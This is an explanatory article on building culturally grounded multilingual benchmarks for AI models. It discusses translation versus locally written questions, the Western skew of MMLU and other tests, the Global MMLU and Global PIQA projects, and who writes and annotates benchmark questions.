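# Culturally grounded multilingual benchmarks for language and vision models

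## What is a culturally grounded benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare artificial intelligence models. Most well-known benchmarks for language models began in English, and researchers usually test a model in Swahili or Korean by translating one of them. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), a survey that counts each language of each dataset separately, finds that 56% of these entries are translated from English, 36% were written originally in the language and 8% are partial adaptations.

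A culturally grounded benchmark takes its questions from the lives of the people who speak the language. The questions may be about a local dish, a school syllabus or the price of a bus ride. Writing questions in the language does not guarantee that they are culturally grounded. For example, a team can write trivia questions in Swahili from Wikipedia pages without covering anything that matters in East Africa.

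### MMLU, and how a test turns answers into a score

Many of the translations come from one English test, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources. Much of the material is American, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination, and questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exams that American high schools offer. The United States is the only country with its own subjects, US history and US foreign policy.

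Every MMLU question has four options. In the original setup, a program reads the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D and counts the highest as its answer, so the model doesn't write a reply. Random guessing scores 25% on average, so raw scores overstate what weak models know. GPT-3, the strongest model of its family in 2020, scored 43.9%. If it guessed evenly among the options whenever it didn't know, it knew about a quarter of the answers, since (43.9 − 25) / (100 − 25) is roughly 0.25.

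*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense in 141 language varieties, offers two other ways to score multiple-choice questions. For models not trained to follow instructions, the scoring program takes the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each complete answer and divides it by the answer's length in bytes, so that long answers are not penalized for their length. Other models write a reply, and the program searches it for the chosen option.

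Short-answer questions give the model no options to choose from. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), which tests local knowledge in 31 languages, scores replies by exact match. A reply counts only if it is identical to an answer on the reference list, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Annotators (the people who write, label or check the questions) add equivalents to that list, such as "four" beside "4", but a correct answer in words they didn't foresee still scores zero. *MSQA* (2026) also uses short answers, on the grounds that options encourage guessing.

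Answers to open-ended questions can take any form, so a person or another language model has to grade them. A model given written criteria is cheaper, but it may not grade Swahili answers reliably if its own Swahili is poor. Some benchmarks use questions that work as both multiple-choice and open-ended. For *CVQA*, a benchmark of questions about pictures, Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) told annotators to write multiple-choice questions that a person could also answer without seeing the choices.

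### Two questions in Swahili

In one MMLU law question, a salesman ignores a warning sign, drives up to a house and sets off an explosive charge under the driveway. The test-taker must decide whether he can recover damages. The question tests tort law, the law on compensation for harm, as American bar candidates learn it. In 2024 OpenAI released MMMLU, a translation of the MMLU test questions into 14 languages, including Swahili (VentureBeat, *OpenAI tackles global language divide with massive multilingual AI dataset release*). *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages* (Makaryan, 2024) reports that OpenAI employed professional translators. The translation includes the law questions, so a model can now be tested on American law in Swahili.

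A Kenyan might instead write a question like this invented one. The conductor of a matatu, a privately run minibus, calls out that the fare is *mbao*. How many shillings does the passenger hand over? The dictionary meaning of *mbao* is timber or planks, but in Nairobi slang it means twenty shillings.

Suppose a model gets both questions wrong. On the law question, the model may be bad at Swahili, or it may be good at Swahili but lack knowledge of American tort law. The translator may also have made a mistake, such as rendering "recover damages" as getting well after an injury, so that a model that correctly answers the Swahili as written is marked wrong. Whether the answer is right or wrong, it doesn't measure the model's knowledge of Kenya.

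The fare question wasn't translated, so a translation error can't explain a wrong answer. The remaining causes are weak language and missing knowledge, which are hard to separate here because not knowing *mbao* could be a gap in Swahili or in knowledge of Nairobi. The question writer could also be at fault, since many fluent Swahili speakers in Tanzania might fail this question.

A model may be weak in Swahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which Kenya's AI safety institute found that models often mixed English into their Swahili replies and misread some prompts.

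Researchers separate a model's language ability from its knowledge by asking the same question in two languages. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) does this for 13 languages. Native speakers selected culture-specific questions from local exams and kept those with a good English translation, so each question can be asked in both languages. The study also uses culturally agnostic questions, which require no cultural, regional or dialect knowledge, from Global MMLU, a 42-language version of MMLU that includes these labels. Hupkes and Bogoychev measure the difference between languages with the mother tongue effect, which is the score on local questions in the local language minus the score on the same questions in English. A model that gets the matatu fare right in English but wrong in Swahili has a language problem, while one that gets it wrong in both probably does not know the fare. However, the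 method reintroduces translation, which can give away the answer, as when a translator writes "twenty shillings" for *mbao*.

### Four ways to make a test outside English

**Machine translation** costs almost nothing, but it isn't available for every language. When *XCOPA* (Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020) tested models in 11 languages, Google Translate did not offer Quechua. Coverage has grown since, but quality is very uneven. For one part of *Global PIQA*, Google's Gemini models translated English questions and native speakers then corrected them. The corrections averaged about 25 characters per question overall, but 274 for Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria, which is closer to writing the question afresh. Uncorrected machine translations can measure how a model handles English content in another language, but translation errors also affect the results by an unknown amount.

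**Human translation**, or post-editing, where a person corrects a machine's draft, reduces that error. It is cheap for short questions. Ponti and colleagues paid an average of £15 an hour, and one translator needed 12 to 20 hours for 600 items, so each language cost £180 to £300. They had also tried crowdsourcing, which cost less but produced poor translations. The cost rises with the amount of text. *Bridging the Gap*, by Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, needed about a million words of human translation to produce test material in eight African languages. Human translation also leaves the subject of each question unchanged. Americans wrote the original questions behind XCOPA, which mention parking meters, mortgages and a judge's gavel. Translators could paraphrase or substitute (a faucet became a pipe in Tamil and Haitian Creole), but a question about the order of events in an American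 courtroom was still about an American courtroom.

**Local exams** save builders from translating questions and from writing most of them. CMMLU for Chinese, KMMLU for Korean and ArabicMMLU are local counterparts of MMLU, and INCLUDE gathers regional material in many languages. Builders still have to find, clean and check the questions, and they can only use this method for languages in which schools set exams. Such tests can measure what an educated person in that country is supposed to know. But many of the questions, such as physics problems in a Korean exam, aren't specific to any country, which is why *The Masked Advantage* needed native speakers to sift them. The exams also mostly leave out everyday knowledge, such as matatu fares.

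**New local writing** takes the most work of the four routes and is the only one that would produce the *mbao* question. Hupkes and Bogoychev collected 500 questions per language this way. Annotators rated how local Wikipedia topics were, native speakers wrote questions about them, a separate group reviewed the questions, and two more people answered each one to expose errors and ambiguity. For *Global PIQA*, over 350 researchers from more than 65 countries took part in return for co-authorship, and the official local part has 100 questions per language. Locally written tests can measure knowledge that is common in a place but rarely written down, but they are small and reflect the outlook of their writers.

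### What translation leaves behind

Even an accurate translation differs from text originally written in the language. Linguists call the difference translationese, a term coined by Gellerstam in 1986. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) summarises research finding that translators tend to use simpler words and sentences, make meanings more explicit and write in a more conventional style, and that machine translations are even less varied. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of English-to-Czech translators who keep English word order although Czech allows other orders. Simple classifiers detect these traces reliably and can even identify the source language. People, including translation experts, are much worse at detecting them (*Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, 2026), so a native speaker's approval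 does not show that a text is free of translationese.

Translated Swahili can differ greatly from the Swahili people write. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) collected written answers from 2,170 people in Kenya. The answers contain urban slang, loanwords and switches between languages, little of which will appear in a professional translation of an American law exam.

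The effect on scores runs in both directions. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) writes it as a sum:

score on the translated test − score on a natural version of the same test = TT + E

TT, the "translation tax", is the number of points a model gains from familiar English structure left over in the translation. E is the number it loses because translation errors distort the meaning. If TT is 4 points and E is 6, the published score is only 2 points too low, and this small net error hides two larger ones. Nobody can measure either term directly, because the natural version of the test does not exist. Professional post-editing can reduce the leftover structure, according to *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025).

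### The same questions everywhere, or different ones

A parallel benchmark asks a model the same questions in every language. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) argue in *XNLI* for translating one set of questions, which keeps the content the same across languages. If separate groups write separate questions, they may understand the task differently, and a gap between French and Swahili scores may only reflect that one group wrote harder questions. They acknowledge as a limitation that a translated set does not capture cultural differences.

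Keeping content the same across languages is difficult. Translators preparing the parallel part of *Global PIQA* found that at least 25 of the language varieties use one verb for "melt" and "dissolve", which ruined a question about sugar. The Ekpeye version omits two questions about compass directions because Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east or west.

A non-parallel benchmark has different questions for each language, so it can ask about local life, such as the fare on a matatu, a minibus used in Nairobi. Translating that question into Finnish would test whether a model can answer questions about Nairobi in Finnish, which hardly anyone needs. But using different questions makes scores harder to compare across languages. If a model scores 80% on the Kenyan questions and 90% on the Finnish ones, the Finnish questions may simply be easier.

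Builders increasingly make both kinds. *Global PIQA* pairs its local questions with 103 culturally agnostic parallel questions in 131 language varieties. In Lingala, a language of central Africa, the best score of any model is 92% on the parallel questions and 72% on the local ones. The real drop is probably larger, because the local questions have two options rather than four and are easier to guess. Correcting for guessing, as for GPT-3 above, gives 89% and 44%. This suggests that the models handle the language but lack the local knowledge. However, with 100 local questions, the 72% could easily be off by several points, and the local questions vary in difficulty from one language to the next.

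### From translated sets to local ones

The early multilingual tests were translations. Conneau and colleagues had 7,500 pairs of English sentences translated into 14 other languages, including Swahili. For each pair, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answers were copied from the English version and mostly still held. But in one Chinese pair "upright" became "sitting upright", so a sentence that had followed from "standing" now contradicted it. XCOPA, released two years later, covered 11 languages from 11 families, chosen for variety.

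In the same year, Clark and colleagues collected questions without using translation. They showed annotators in each of 11 languages the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked them to write questions they wanted answered. One Bengali annotator asked about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that an English question writer would be unlikely to think of. But Hupkes and Bogoychev point out that the procedure did not steer annotators towards local topics.

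Multilingual tests that do steer people that way have multiplied since 2024, when CVQA covered 39 country-language pairs. MultiLoKo and the first version of Global PIQA followed in 2025. *CulturALL* (2026) used 15 volunteer annotators, most of them native speakers of the language they worked on, and MSQA came later that year. Translation is still common, as the 56% in the survey shows. Europe and East Asia depend on it most, and Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of native writing.

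### What builders count as culture

There is no agreed definition of culture, so these projects use working ones. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that culture is hard to define and use common knowledge as a proxy, meaning what people in a region generally share about such things as dishes, places and history. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (2024) starts from a group's way of life and looks for shared concepts and the common sense that goes with them, such as the expectation that Germans waltz at weddings. *Global PIQA* uses a rule that annotators can apply quickly. A question is culturally specific if it uses words that do not translate well into English (as the *mbao* question does), if it describes particular holidays, folklore, traditions or sayings, or if the right answer probably varies by region.

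Researchers disagree about whether a benchmark that meets such a rule tests culture. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, a synthesis of more than 50 papers, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) accepts that stand-ins such as country, language or food are to some extent unavoidable, but warns that a benchmark built on them may cover only a small part of culture, such as trivia.

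## How much of a standard test depends on Western knowledge?

Some MMLU subjects, such as US history, are plainly American, but questions on accounting, philosophy and prehistory can also depend on knowing a particular place or culture. To find out how many do, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (*Global MMLU*, 2025) asked 200 paid professionals and volunteers to read 2,850 questions. The sample included 50 random questions from each of the test's 57 subjects.

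The annotators read each question in the original English and marked whether answering it correctly required cultural knowledge, geographic knowledge, or knowledge of a dialect. If it required cultural or geographic knowledge, they also picked the culture or region from a list. Each question had at least three annotators, and some had ten. A question got a tag if at least half of its annotators chose that tag. Questions with at least one tag counted as culturally sensitive, and the rest as culturally agnostic.

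### What the annotators counted

One question asks which of four statements about voting behavior in the United States is false. The false statement is that registered voters with a GED, a certificate equivalent to a high school diploma, are less likely to vote than high school dropouts. The annotators' instructions used this question as an example and gave it two tags, one because voting practices are cultural and the other because the question names a geographic area.

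A question can have a tag without requiring cultural knowledge. Another example is an economics question about the opportunity costs of a "Mom & Pop"-owned business, which has a dialect tag because it uses the American phrase for a small family firm. A student who knows what an opportunity cost is can answer it without having heard the phrase.

The instructions were broad in other ways too. Miles, gallons and pounds counted as geographic knowledge, and so did laws, which would cover the question about the salesman and the exploding driveway. References to philosophy, including Hume's ideas and logical fallacies, counted as cultural. Gravity, the rules of soccer and the definition of a peninsula did not count. More than 80% of the philosophy questions were labeled sensitive, partly because of this rule. A team that considered Hume part of any philosophy student's education, in any country,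 would have found fewer.

Annotators mostly agreed. They agreed on every anatomy question but disagreed in six subjects, including high school US history. They disagreed most in Moral Scenarios, where every sampled question ended up with a tag. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) explain in the longer first version of *Global MMLU* that these questions ask for a judgment by "moral standards in the US". Readers could reasonably differ on whether that phrase makes a question American when people in most countries would judge the behavior the same way.

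### Who the sensitive questions are about

The annotators tagged 792 of the 2,850 questions, or 28%, as culturally sensitive. Of these, 54.7% needed only geographic knowledge, 32.7% only cultural knowledge and 0.5% only dialect knowledge. The rest needed a combination of these.

Western culture received 86.5% of the culture tags, South Asian culture 4.0%, East Asian 3.1%, Middle Eastern 2.7% and African 1.1%. Of the questions tagged Western, 73.9% were about the United States and 8% about the United Kingdom. Among the region tags, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% for Europe.

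These percentages are shares of the tags, so they are easy to misread. Singh and colleagues themselves write in their introduction that 28% of the sampled questions require Western-centric knowledge, but that figure includes the questions about India and Iraq. About two thirds of the sensitive questions needed geographic knowledge, and roughly 85% of those were about North America or Europe, so such questions made up about 16% of the sample.

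The sensitive questions are also concentrated in a few subjects. Twelve subjects had none at all.

| Subject group | Questions read | Culturally sensitive | Questions in the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 (68%) | 4,705 |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 (35%) | 3,077 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 950 | 23 (2%) | 3,153 |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 (5%) | 1,505 |
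| Business | 200 | 36 (18%) | 719 |
| Other (trivia and global facts) | 100 | 64 (64%) | 883 |

The paper's text gives 30 sensitive STEM questions, or about 3%, but only 23 fits the total of 792.

The last column matters because the sample took 50 questions from every subject, even though professional law has 1,534 questions in the full test and abstract algebra has 100. As a result, the humanities make up 23% of the sample but 34% of the full test. Weighting each group's rate by its size in the full test gives a sensitive share of about 36%. This estimate is rough because subjects within a group also differ in size, but it suggests that 28% is too low for MMLU as people normally run it, with every question counting equally.

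A culturally sensitive question can still be fair. A question about the colored powder that people throw at Holi, a Hindu festival, needs cultural knowledge and would be a good question in a test for India. A question about American voters is fair in a test of American politics. The bias comes from the mix of questions, when people use a test with so many American ones as a general measure of knowledge in Swahili or Korean.

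The labels also miss some problems. The annotators saw only English, so they couldn't flag questions that become confusing in translation, and they didn't judge whether a question clashes with its readers' values. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) summarizes work by Nacar and colleagues, who examined the Arabic MMLU using human ratings and automated measures. They found that its questions on religion and morality didn't match Arab norms, and that some of the content was offensive.

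### Turning the labels into a test in 42 languages

Singh and colleagues then built Global MMLU, which has all 14,042 MMLU test questions in 42 languages including English. They translated the whole test with Google Translate, then replaced or corrected as much of the output as they could.

Some languages received much more human translation or correction than others. Paid professionals corrected the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions. For ten more languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, the builders reused the professional translations in OpenAI's MMMLU. Volunteers worked on another 11, including Amharic, Czech and Vietnamese. A language needed only 50 human-translated questions to join this group, so most of the text in these versions is still machine-translated. The other 16 languages have only machine translations.

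Only the 2,850 English questions that annotators read, about a fifth of the test, are labeled sensitive or agnostic. The builders copied these labels to the other 41 languages, so each language has 792 sensitive questions and 2,058 agnostic ones.

A smaller version, Global MMLU Lite, has 200 sensitive and 200 agnostic questions in each of 15 languages, all translated or corrected by people. It leaves out subjects that had only one kind of question, so its two halves cover similar subjects. In the full version the subjects differ, with 56% of the sensitive questions coming from the humanities and 45% of the agnostic ones from STEM.

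This difference in subjects can reverse a result. On the full subsets, the large open models scored higher on sensitive questions (66.8%) than on agnostic ones (61.6%), but the sensitive subset has relatively few questions on mathematics and medicine, where these models were weaker. On Lite, models generally did worse on the sensitive questions.

Global MMLU adds no new questions. A developer can use it to set aside the questions about American voters, but not to replace them with questions about matatu fares, for example.

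### Do the sensitive questions change which model wins?

If some models know more about the West than others, the choice of questions could affect which model ranks highest. Singh and colleagues tested this with 14 models, from open ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each language they ranked the models on all 2,850 annotated questions, ranked them again on each subset, and counted how many places the models moved. The average shift was 3.7 places on the agnostic subset and 7.3 on the sensitive one.

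These totals cover all 14 models. The average model moved about a quarter of a place on the agnostic subset and half a place on the sensitive one. A swap between two neighbors in the ranking counts as two places, so the 7.3 places on the sensitive subset amount to fewer than four swaps. The shift varied a lot by language. In Chinese, 12 of the 14 models moved on the sensitive subset, by 16 places in total, while in English the total shift was four places on each subset.

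The sensitive subset would probably have moved the rankings more even if culture played no role, because it is smaller. A model's overall score is the average of its two subset scores, weighted by the number of questions, so its score on the 792 sensitive questions is always 2.6 times as far from the overall score as its score on the 2,058 agnostic ones. For example, a model with 70% overall and 73% on the sensitive questions, a difference of 3 points, must have about 68.8% on the agnostic ones, a difference of 1.2 points. The same would happen with a random split into groups of these sizes.

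The two halves of Lite are the same size, so comparing them is fairer. In the paper's results for seven models in 15 languages, the rank shifts total 56 places on the agnostic half and 40 on the sensitive half, the reverse of the main result. This weakens the claim that cultural content causes the rankings to shift, though seven models and 200 questions per half are too few to show that agnostic questions are less stable.

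Rankings also change because the gaps between models are small. A model that would get 65% of such questions right in the long run will typically score within about 1.7 points of that on a set of 792, so two models a point apart can easily swap places. The mix of subjects also affects the rankings. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B lost three places on the sensitive subset in French, German, Hindi, Spanish and even Chinese. A model better at mathematics than at history would fall in the same way, however much it knew about the West.

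A later study, *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), ranked 29 models separately on sensitive and agnostic questions from translated MMLU and found little difference between the two rankings. Kendall's tau was .91 to .94, which means that about 96% of model pairs were in the same order in both.

One difference remains on Lite, where each model's score varied more from language to language on the sensitive half than on the agnostic half. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because translation errors do more damage to questions full of cultural references, and because models learned mostly from Western text and text in widely used languages.

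The gaps between languages are now fairly small for the best models, at least in larger languages. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety and cultural sensitivity, reports that ten frontier models averaged 89.2% in English on 500 Global MMLU questions, half of them sensitive. The lowest average among the ten languages was 84.4%, in Korean.

### American habits in other standard tests

MMLU isn't unusual. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, searched 11 well-known English benchmarks for spellings, date formats, time formats and units of measurement that vary between countries. Most matches in every benchmark were American, from 62.4% in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, to 94.4% in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

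Those percentages exclude questions with no such marker. Only 7.6% of TruthfulQA questions had one, compared with 26.6% in MMLU and 78% in DROP, a reading comprehension test. The pattern also depends partly on spelling. With spelling excluded, American forms were still in the majority in eight of the 11 benchmarks, but not in MedQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) or ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions).

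A marker of this kind shows where a question came from, but not what a person must know to answer it. The spelling "color" in a physics question doesn't cause anyone to get it wrong. Spelling and formatting conventions do matter when a program compares a model's answer with a reference. When Nayeem and Rafiei rewrote correct DROP answers with a different spelling, date format or time format, the official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%. The estimate is imprecise, and the drop could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 92 points, but even 36 points is a heavy penalty for answers that mean the same thing. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU mostly avoid this problem because the program only checks a letter.

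New tests still cover topics unevenly. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, takes 78% of its items from Wikipedia content about North America. Models did worst on the African and Asian items, which barely affect the overall score. The paper acknowledges the problem and calls for better balance.

### SimpleQA and Chatbot Arena

In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited two influential tests, SimpleQA and Chatbot Arena. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions in English, each with a single answer that its makers consider indisputable. In Chatbot Arena, users type whatever they like, compare the replies of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes are used to rank the models.

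SimpleQA has 362 questions about the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), or 8.4% of the test. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of the Colombian questions ask when a municipality was founded. Zahra and colleagues traced those 117 questions, one in every 37 in the benchmark, to a single contributor. Without Colombia, the Global South's share falls to 5.4%. Counting questions by country would therefore make the test's coverage look broader than it is.

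The rest of the SimpleQA audit relies on a scoring scheme, and it is much weaker. Each question gets 0 to 2 points on six criteria, and more points are worse. The criteria are whether the question

- assumes a Western frame of reference,
- depends on English-language archives for its evidence,
- demands one indisputable truth,
- presents individuals as the ones who make things happen,
- ignores the Global South or views it through a colonial lens,
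- excludes oral and community knowledge.

The average was 1.78 out of a possible 12. All 4,326 questions got 1 point for English-language archives, so that criterion accounts for more than half of the average and doesn't distinguish between questions. In Zahra and colleagues' own scheme, 1 point means that sources are mainly English and alternatives exist. This conflicts with their conclusion that every question requires checking against English-language archives. Some of the Colombian questions also cite Spanish Wikipedia.

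Two people independently scored 52 of the questions, and the team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Even after the raters discussed their differences, alpha was only .44 for Western reference, and it was worse than chance for individuals (−.24) and the Global South (−.40). The raters agreed well on the single-truth criterion (.94) and fairly well on oral knowledge (.76). But a simple program made the first pass over the full set. When a language model applied the written criteria to the 52 questions, it matched the program's scores for oral knowledge only 25% of the time.

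The team also wrote 50 questions, on subjects such as oral traditions and non-Western mathematics, to show that the scheme can identify a better test. These averaged 0.64, which is 1.14 points lower than SimpleQA. A full point of that gap comes from the archive criterion, on which all 50 questions scored zero. Since the team wrote both the scheme and the questions, the result mainly shows that people can write questions to fit the scheme.

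For Chatbot Arena, Zahra and colleagues examined 600 conversations from a public collection. English was the language of 76.3% of the prompts but, by the estimate they use, of only 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each. Zahra and colleagues conclude that the ranking reflects the tastes of English-speaking early adopters. The imbalance is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the collection dates from 2023 and may not resemble the site's current traffic. The language of a prompt is also a poor guide to where its writer lives, since many people in Nairobi or Mumbai write to chatbots in English.

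## Who writes the questions, and how are they recruited?

One contributor wrote all 117 SimpleQA questions about Colombian municipalities. In a benchmark with only 100 questions per language, one person sometimes writes all the questions for a language, so it matters who that person is, but readers can rarely find out. Of the 51 multilingual benchmarks covered in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, only eight include information on annotators' demographics, such as origin or education, and 17 include information on pay. Researchers created most of the datasets, while community volunteers and crowd workers created a small minority.

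The same gap exists in language research generally. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. On a hand-coded sample, the model agreed with the final labels about as well as human coders agreed with one another. Authors explained how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks, but gave language proficiency for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%. These figures measure only what authors reported, and a team may have tested its annotators' Swahili without writing it down.

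### What contributors get, and who is missing

Benchmark builders can recruit question writers for almost no cash by offering co-authorship. Organizers announce a project, volunteers write questions, and those whose questions meet the standard become co-authors. The organizers mostly screen the questions rather than the people who write them. Most of the writers are researchers, because a publication matters much more to a doctoral student than to a minibus conductor.

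Crowd platforms pay people for short online tasks. One Javanese speaker who took part in *Global PIQA* hired five people through Prolific to write questions, paid them £8 an hour, well above the Indonesian minimum wage, and reviewed their questions. Platforms reach people outside universities, but only those with an account, and benchmark builders are unlikely to find many Ekpeye speakers on them.

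Builders can also approach people directly. *Native Design Bias* (2024), a study of how language models respond to native and non-native English, did this because the team hoped to get better annotations than a platform would give. They asked annotators for their native language, their level of English and how often they used it.

Translators hired through agencies or as freelancers have proven language skills, and they can be cheap for short texts like XCOPA's. But they mostly work in the standard written language, and their training would not lead them to write a question about *mbao*.

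OpenAI worked with Indian experts on IndQA, its test of Indian languages and culture, partly because specialists can write questions that ordinary speakers can't. Specialists have no particular advantage on everyday habits, and BLEnD, a test covering 16 countries, turned to ordinary people instead.

Community groups bring together people who already work on their own languages. Masakhane does this for African languages and SEACrowd for Southeast Asian ones, while AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, works on the languages of India. *The State and Fate* attributes the high share of native writing in Sub-Saharan Africa to datasets such as MasakhaNER, which labels names of people and places in African-language text. It also counts IrokoBench as native writing, but *Global PIQA* classes that benchmark as a translation, so the share may be somewhat too high.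 Many members of these groups are also researchers, so benchmark builders who recruit through them don't necessarily reach a different part of society.

### How Global PIQA found its authors

Global PIQA used several of these recruitment methods. Its organizers announced the project in late June 2025 on a mailing list for linguists, on social media, through Masakhane and on the chat server of EleutherAI, a research group. They also wrote to researchers who had built models or benchmarks for particular languages, and asked contributors to recruit speakers of languages that were still missing.

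Groups had until September 15 to write at least 100 questions in their language. The organizers chose that number to be low enough not to discourage people but high enough to make them think carefully about their questions. Groups could send early samples for feedback, and the organizers held question-and-answer meetings at times that suited different time zones. The organizers also helped groups fix weak submissions where they could, and accepted late submissions in languages that were still missing.

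Each question has a prompt and two possible answers. In the guidelines, writers were asked for questions that an average native speaker could probably answer, and were encouraged to cover topics such as local food, customs, religion and folklore. The wrong answer had to be similar to the right one but not absurd.

The questions came from 146 groups and cover 136 language varieties. Some groups were large, such as Linguistics Island, a community of linguists that wrote 974 questions in Yoruba and sets in six other languages of Nigeria, while the Ekpeye questions came from one speaker. A group in Peru spent a month adapting sentences its members had heard from family and friends. An Indian group read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural.

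### Drafting by hand and with language models

Of the 146 groups, 128 drafted their questions entirely by hand. Another 16 had language models write first drafts, which native speakers then filtered and edited.

Three groups that used language models to draft questions discarded or rewrote most of the drafts. An Indonesian group prompted GPT-4o for culturally specific questions and kept 14.6% of them. A Japanese group asked ChatGPT for 300 questions that required knowledge of Japanese norms and kept 66 (22.0%). It also had ChatGPT translate 145 questions from the original English PIQA and substitute Japanese details, and kept 35 of those. A Tamil group found its drafts so generic, obvious or culturally inaccurate that it wrote or rewrote nearly all the questions itself.

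At an acceptance rate of 14.6%, native speakers have to read about seven drafts for every question they keep, so using a model may not save them much work. These were models available in 2025, and newer ones may write better drafts. But a model can only write questions about things it has some knowledge of, so its drafts are a poor way to find gaps in that knowledge.

### Cutting each language to 100 questions

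The groups submitted about 31,000 questions. The organizers removed roughly 2,000 that were trivial or didn't fit the task, such as logic puzzles, which left 29,100. Hindi and Yoruba had about 1,400 each, while many other languages had barely 100.

The organizers kept exactly 100 questions per language so that every language had the same weight. Where there were enough questions, they first dropped those that shared most of their words with another question and those whose two answers differed greatly in length, because some models favor shorter answers. They then drew at random from the culturally specific questions and used others only when those ran out. Within each type, they took questions drafted without a language model before those drafted with one.

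This raised the share of culturally specific questions from 40.8% to 59.9% and cut the share drafted with models from 9.6% to 4.1%. A test with this mix is good for finding gaps in local knowledge, but it doesn't show what the groups would have produced in a random sample.

The 59.9% figure probably overstates how many questions need local knowledge. One of the lead authors, a native English speaker, assigned most of the labels by reading English translations, many of them machine-generated and uncorrected. When a translation was too poor to understand, this author tended to label the question culturally specific. *Global PIQA* also acknowledges that many questions mention a local dish or tradition but can be answered without knowing anything about it, like the "Mom & Pop" question in MMLU.

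The share of culturally specific questions also varies widely by language, from 100% for Amharic, Korean and Yoruba to 16% for Swahili and 3% for Canadian French. Two groups had written 392 questions in Swahili, but only 16 of those that passed the filters can have been labeled culturally specific, because the organizers used questions with that label before any others. A model could therefore score well in Swahili while knowing very little about Kenya or Tanzania.

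Some questions in this part of the benchmark were translated into their language rather than written in it. One group adapted questions from Indian textbooks for competitive exams and translated them into 12 languages, including Punjabi and Nagamese. Only 17% of the final questions in each of those two languages count as culturally specific. Another group wrote one set of questions together and translated it into eight varieties of Arabic, so those questions are local to the Arab world but not to Algeria or Syria in particular.

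### Do co-authors write better questions than paid workers?

The organizers argue that co-authors are experts who benefit from the finished benchmark, whereas paid outsiders have little reason to write good questions rather than quick ones.

The quality of the results partly supports this. For 12 language varieties, native speakers who answered a group's questions without seeing the key, or labeled them independently, matched the expected answers 95.1% of the time on average. However, groups that chose to run such a check were probably more careful than the rest. The organizers also found two datasets in which the right and wrong answers were often reversed, and 22 of the 100 Malayalam questions first chosen for the final set turned out to make no sense in Malayalam. Co-authorship rewards people for getting their questions accepted, not necessarily for writing the best questions they can.

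The paid Javanese writers did about as well as the co-authors on the only measure available for both, the share of questions labeled culturally specific. That share was 62% for the final Javanese questions, slightly above the average for all languages. This is weak evidence, since the label is crude and a motivated researcher reviewed the work. In a proper comparison, paid workers and co-authors would get the same instructions in the same language, and other speakers would judge the questions without knowing who wrote them.

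Researchers are an unrepresentative part of any society, even if co-authors take more care. They have spent many years in education, usually read English, and often live abroad. *Global PIQA* acknowledges that its questions reflect the people who wrote them and may contain stereotypes. The two people who wrote the Albanian questions live mainly outside the Albanian-speaking region and warn that this may have affected their choice of topics. Both writers in the Ukrainian group come from western Ukraine.

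I think this objection is stronger than the argument about motivation, because extra care can't make up for missing experience. A researcher who has never worked on a farm may write an excellent question about a university canteen, but won't think to ask when to plant cassava. Some groups partly filled such gaps by consulting others. The Czech group, for example, asked younger people to check questions that used teenage slang.

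Sanctions can also limit who takes part. An earlier version of Global PIQA included authors at institutions under US sanctions. When major machine learning venues clarified that they couldn't review papers with such authors, the organizers removed these people and their data and redid the work. The benchmark has no indigenous languages of the Americas, and its only language from Oceania is Hawaiian.

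### Asking communities for what isn't online

Benchmark builders can reach beyond researchers by asking people for pieces of local knowledge, which is easier than writing a whole test question. Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) did this for the SCALE repository in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*. The repository contains names of cultural items, such as the kimono for Japan and lavash, a flatbread, for Armenia. Builders can turn these into questions or use them to see which countries a model tends to mention.

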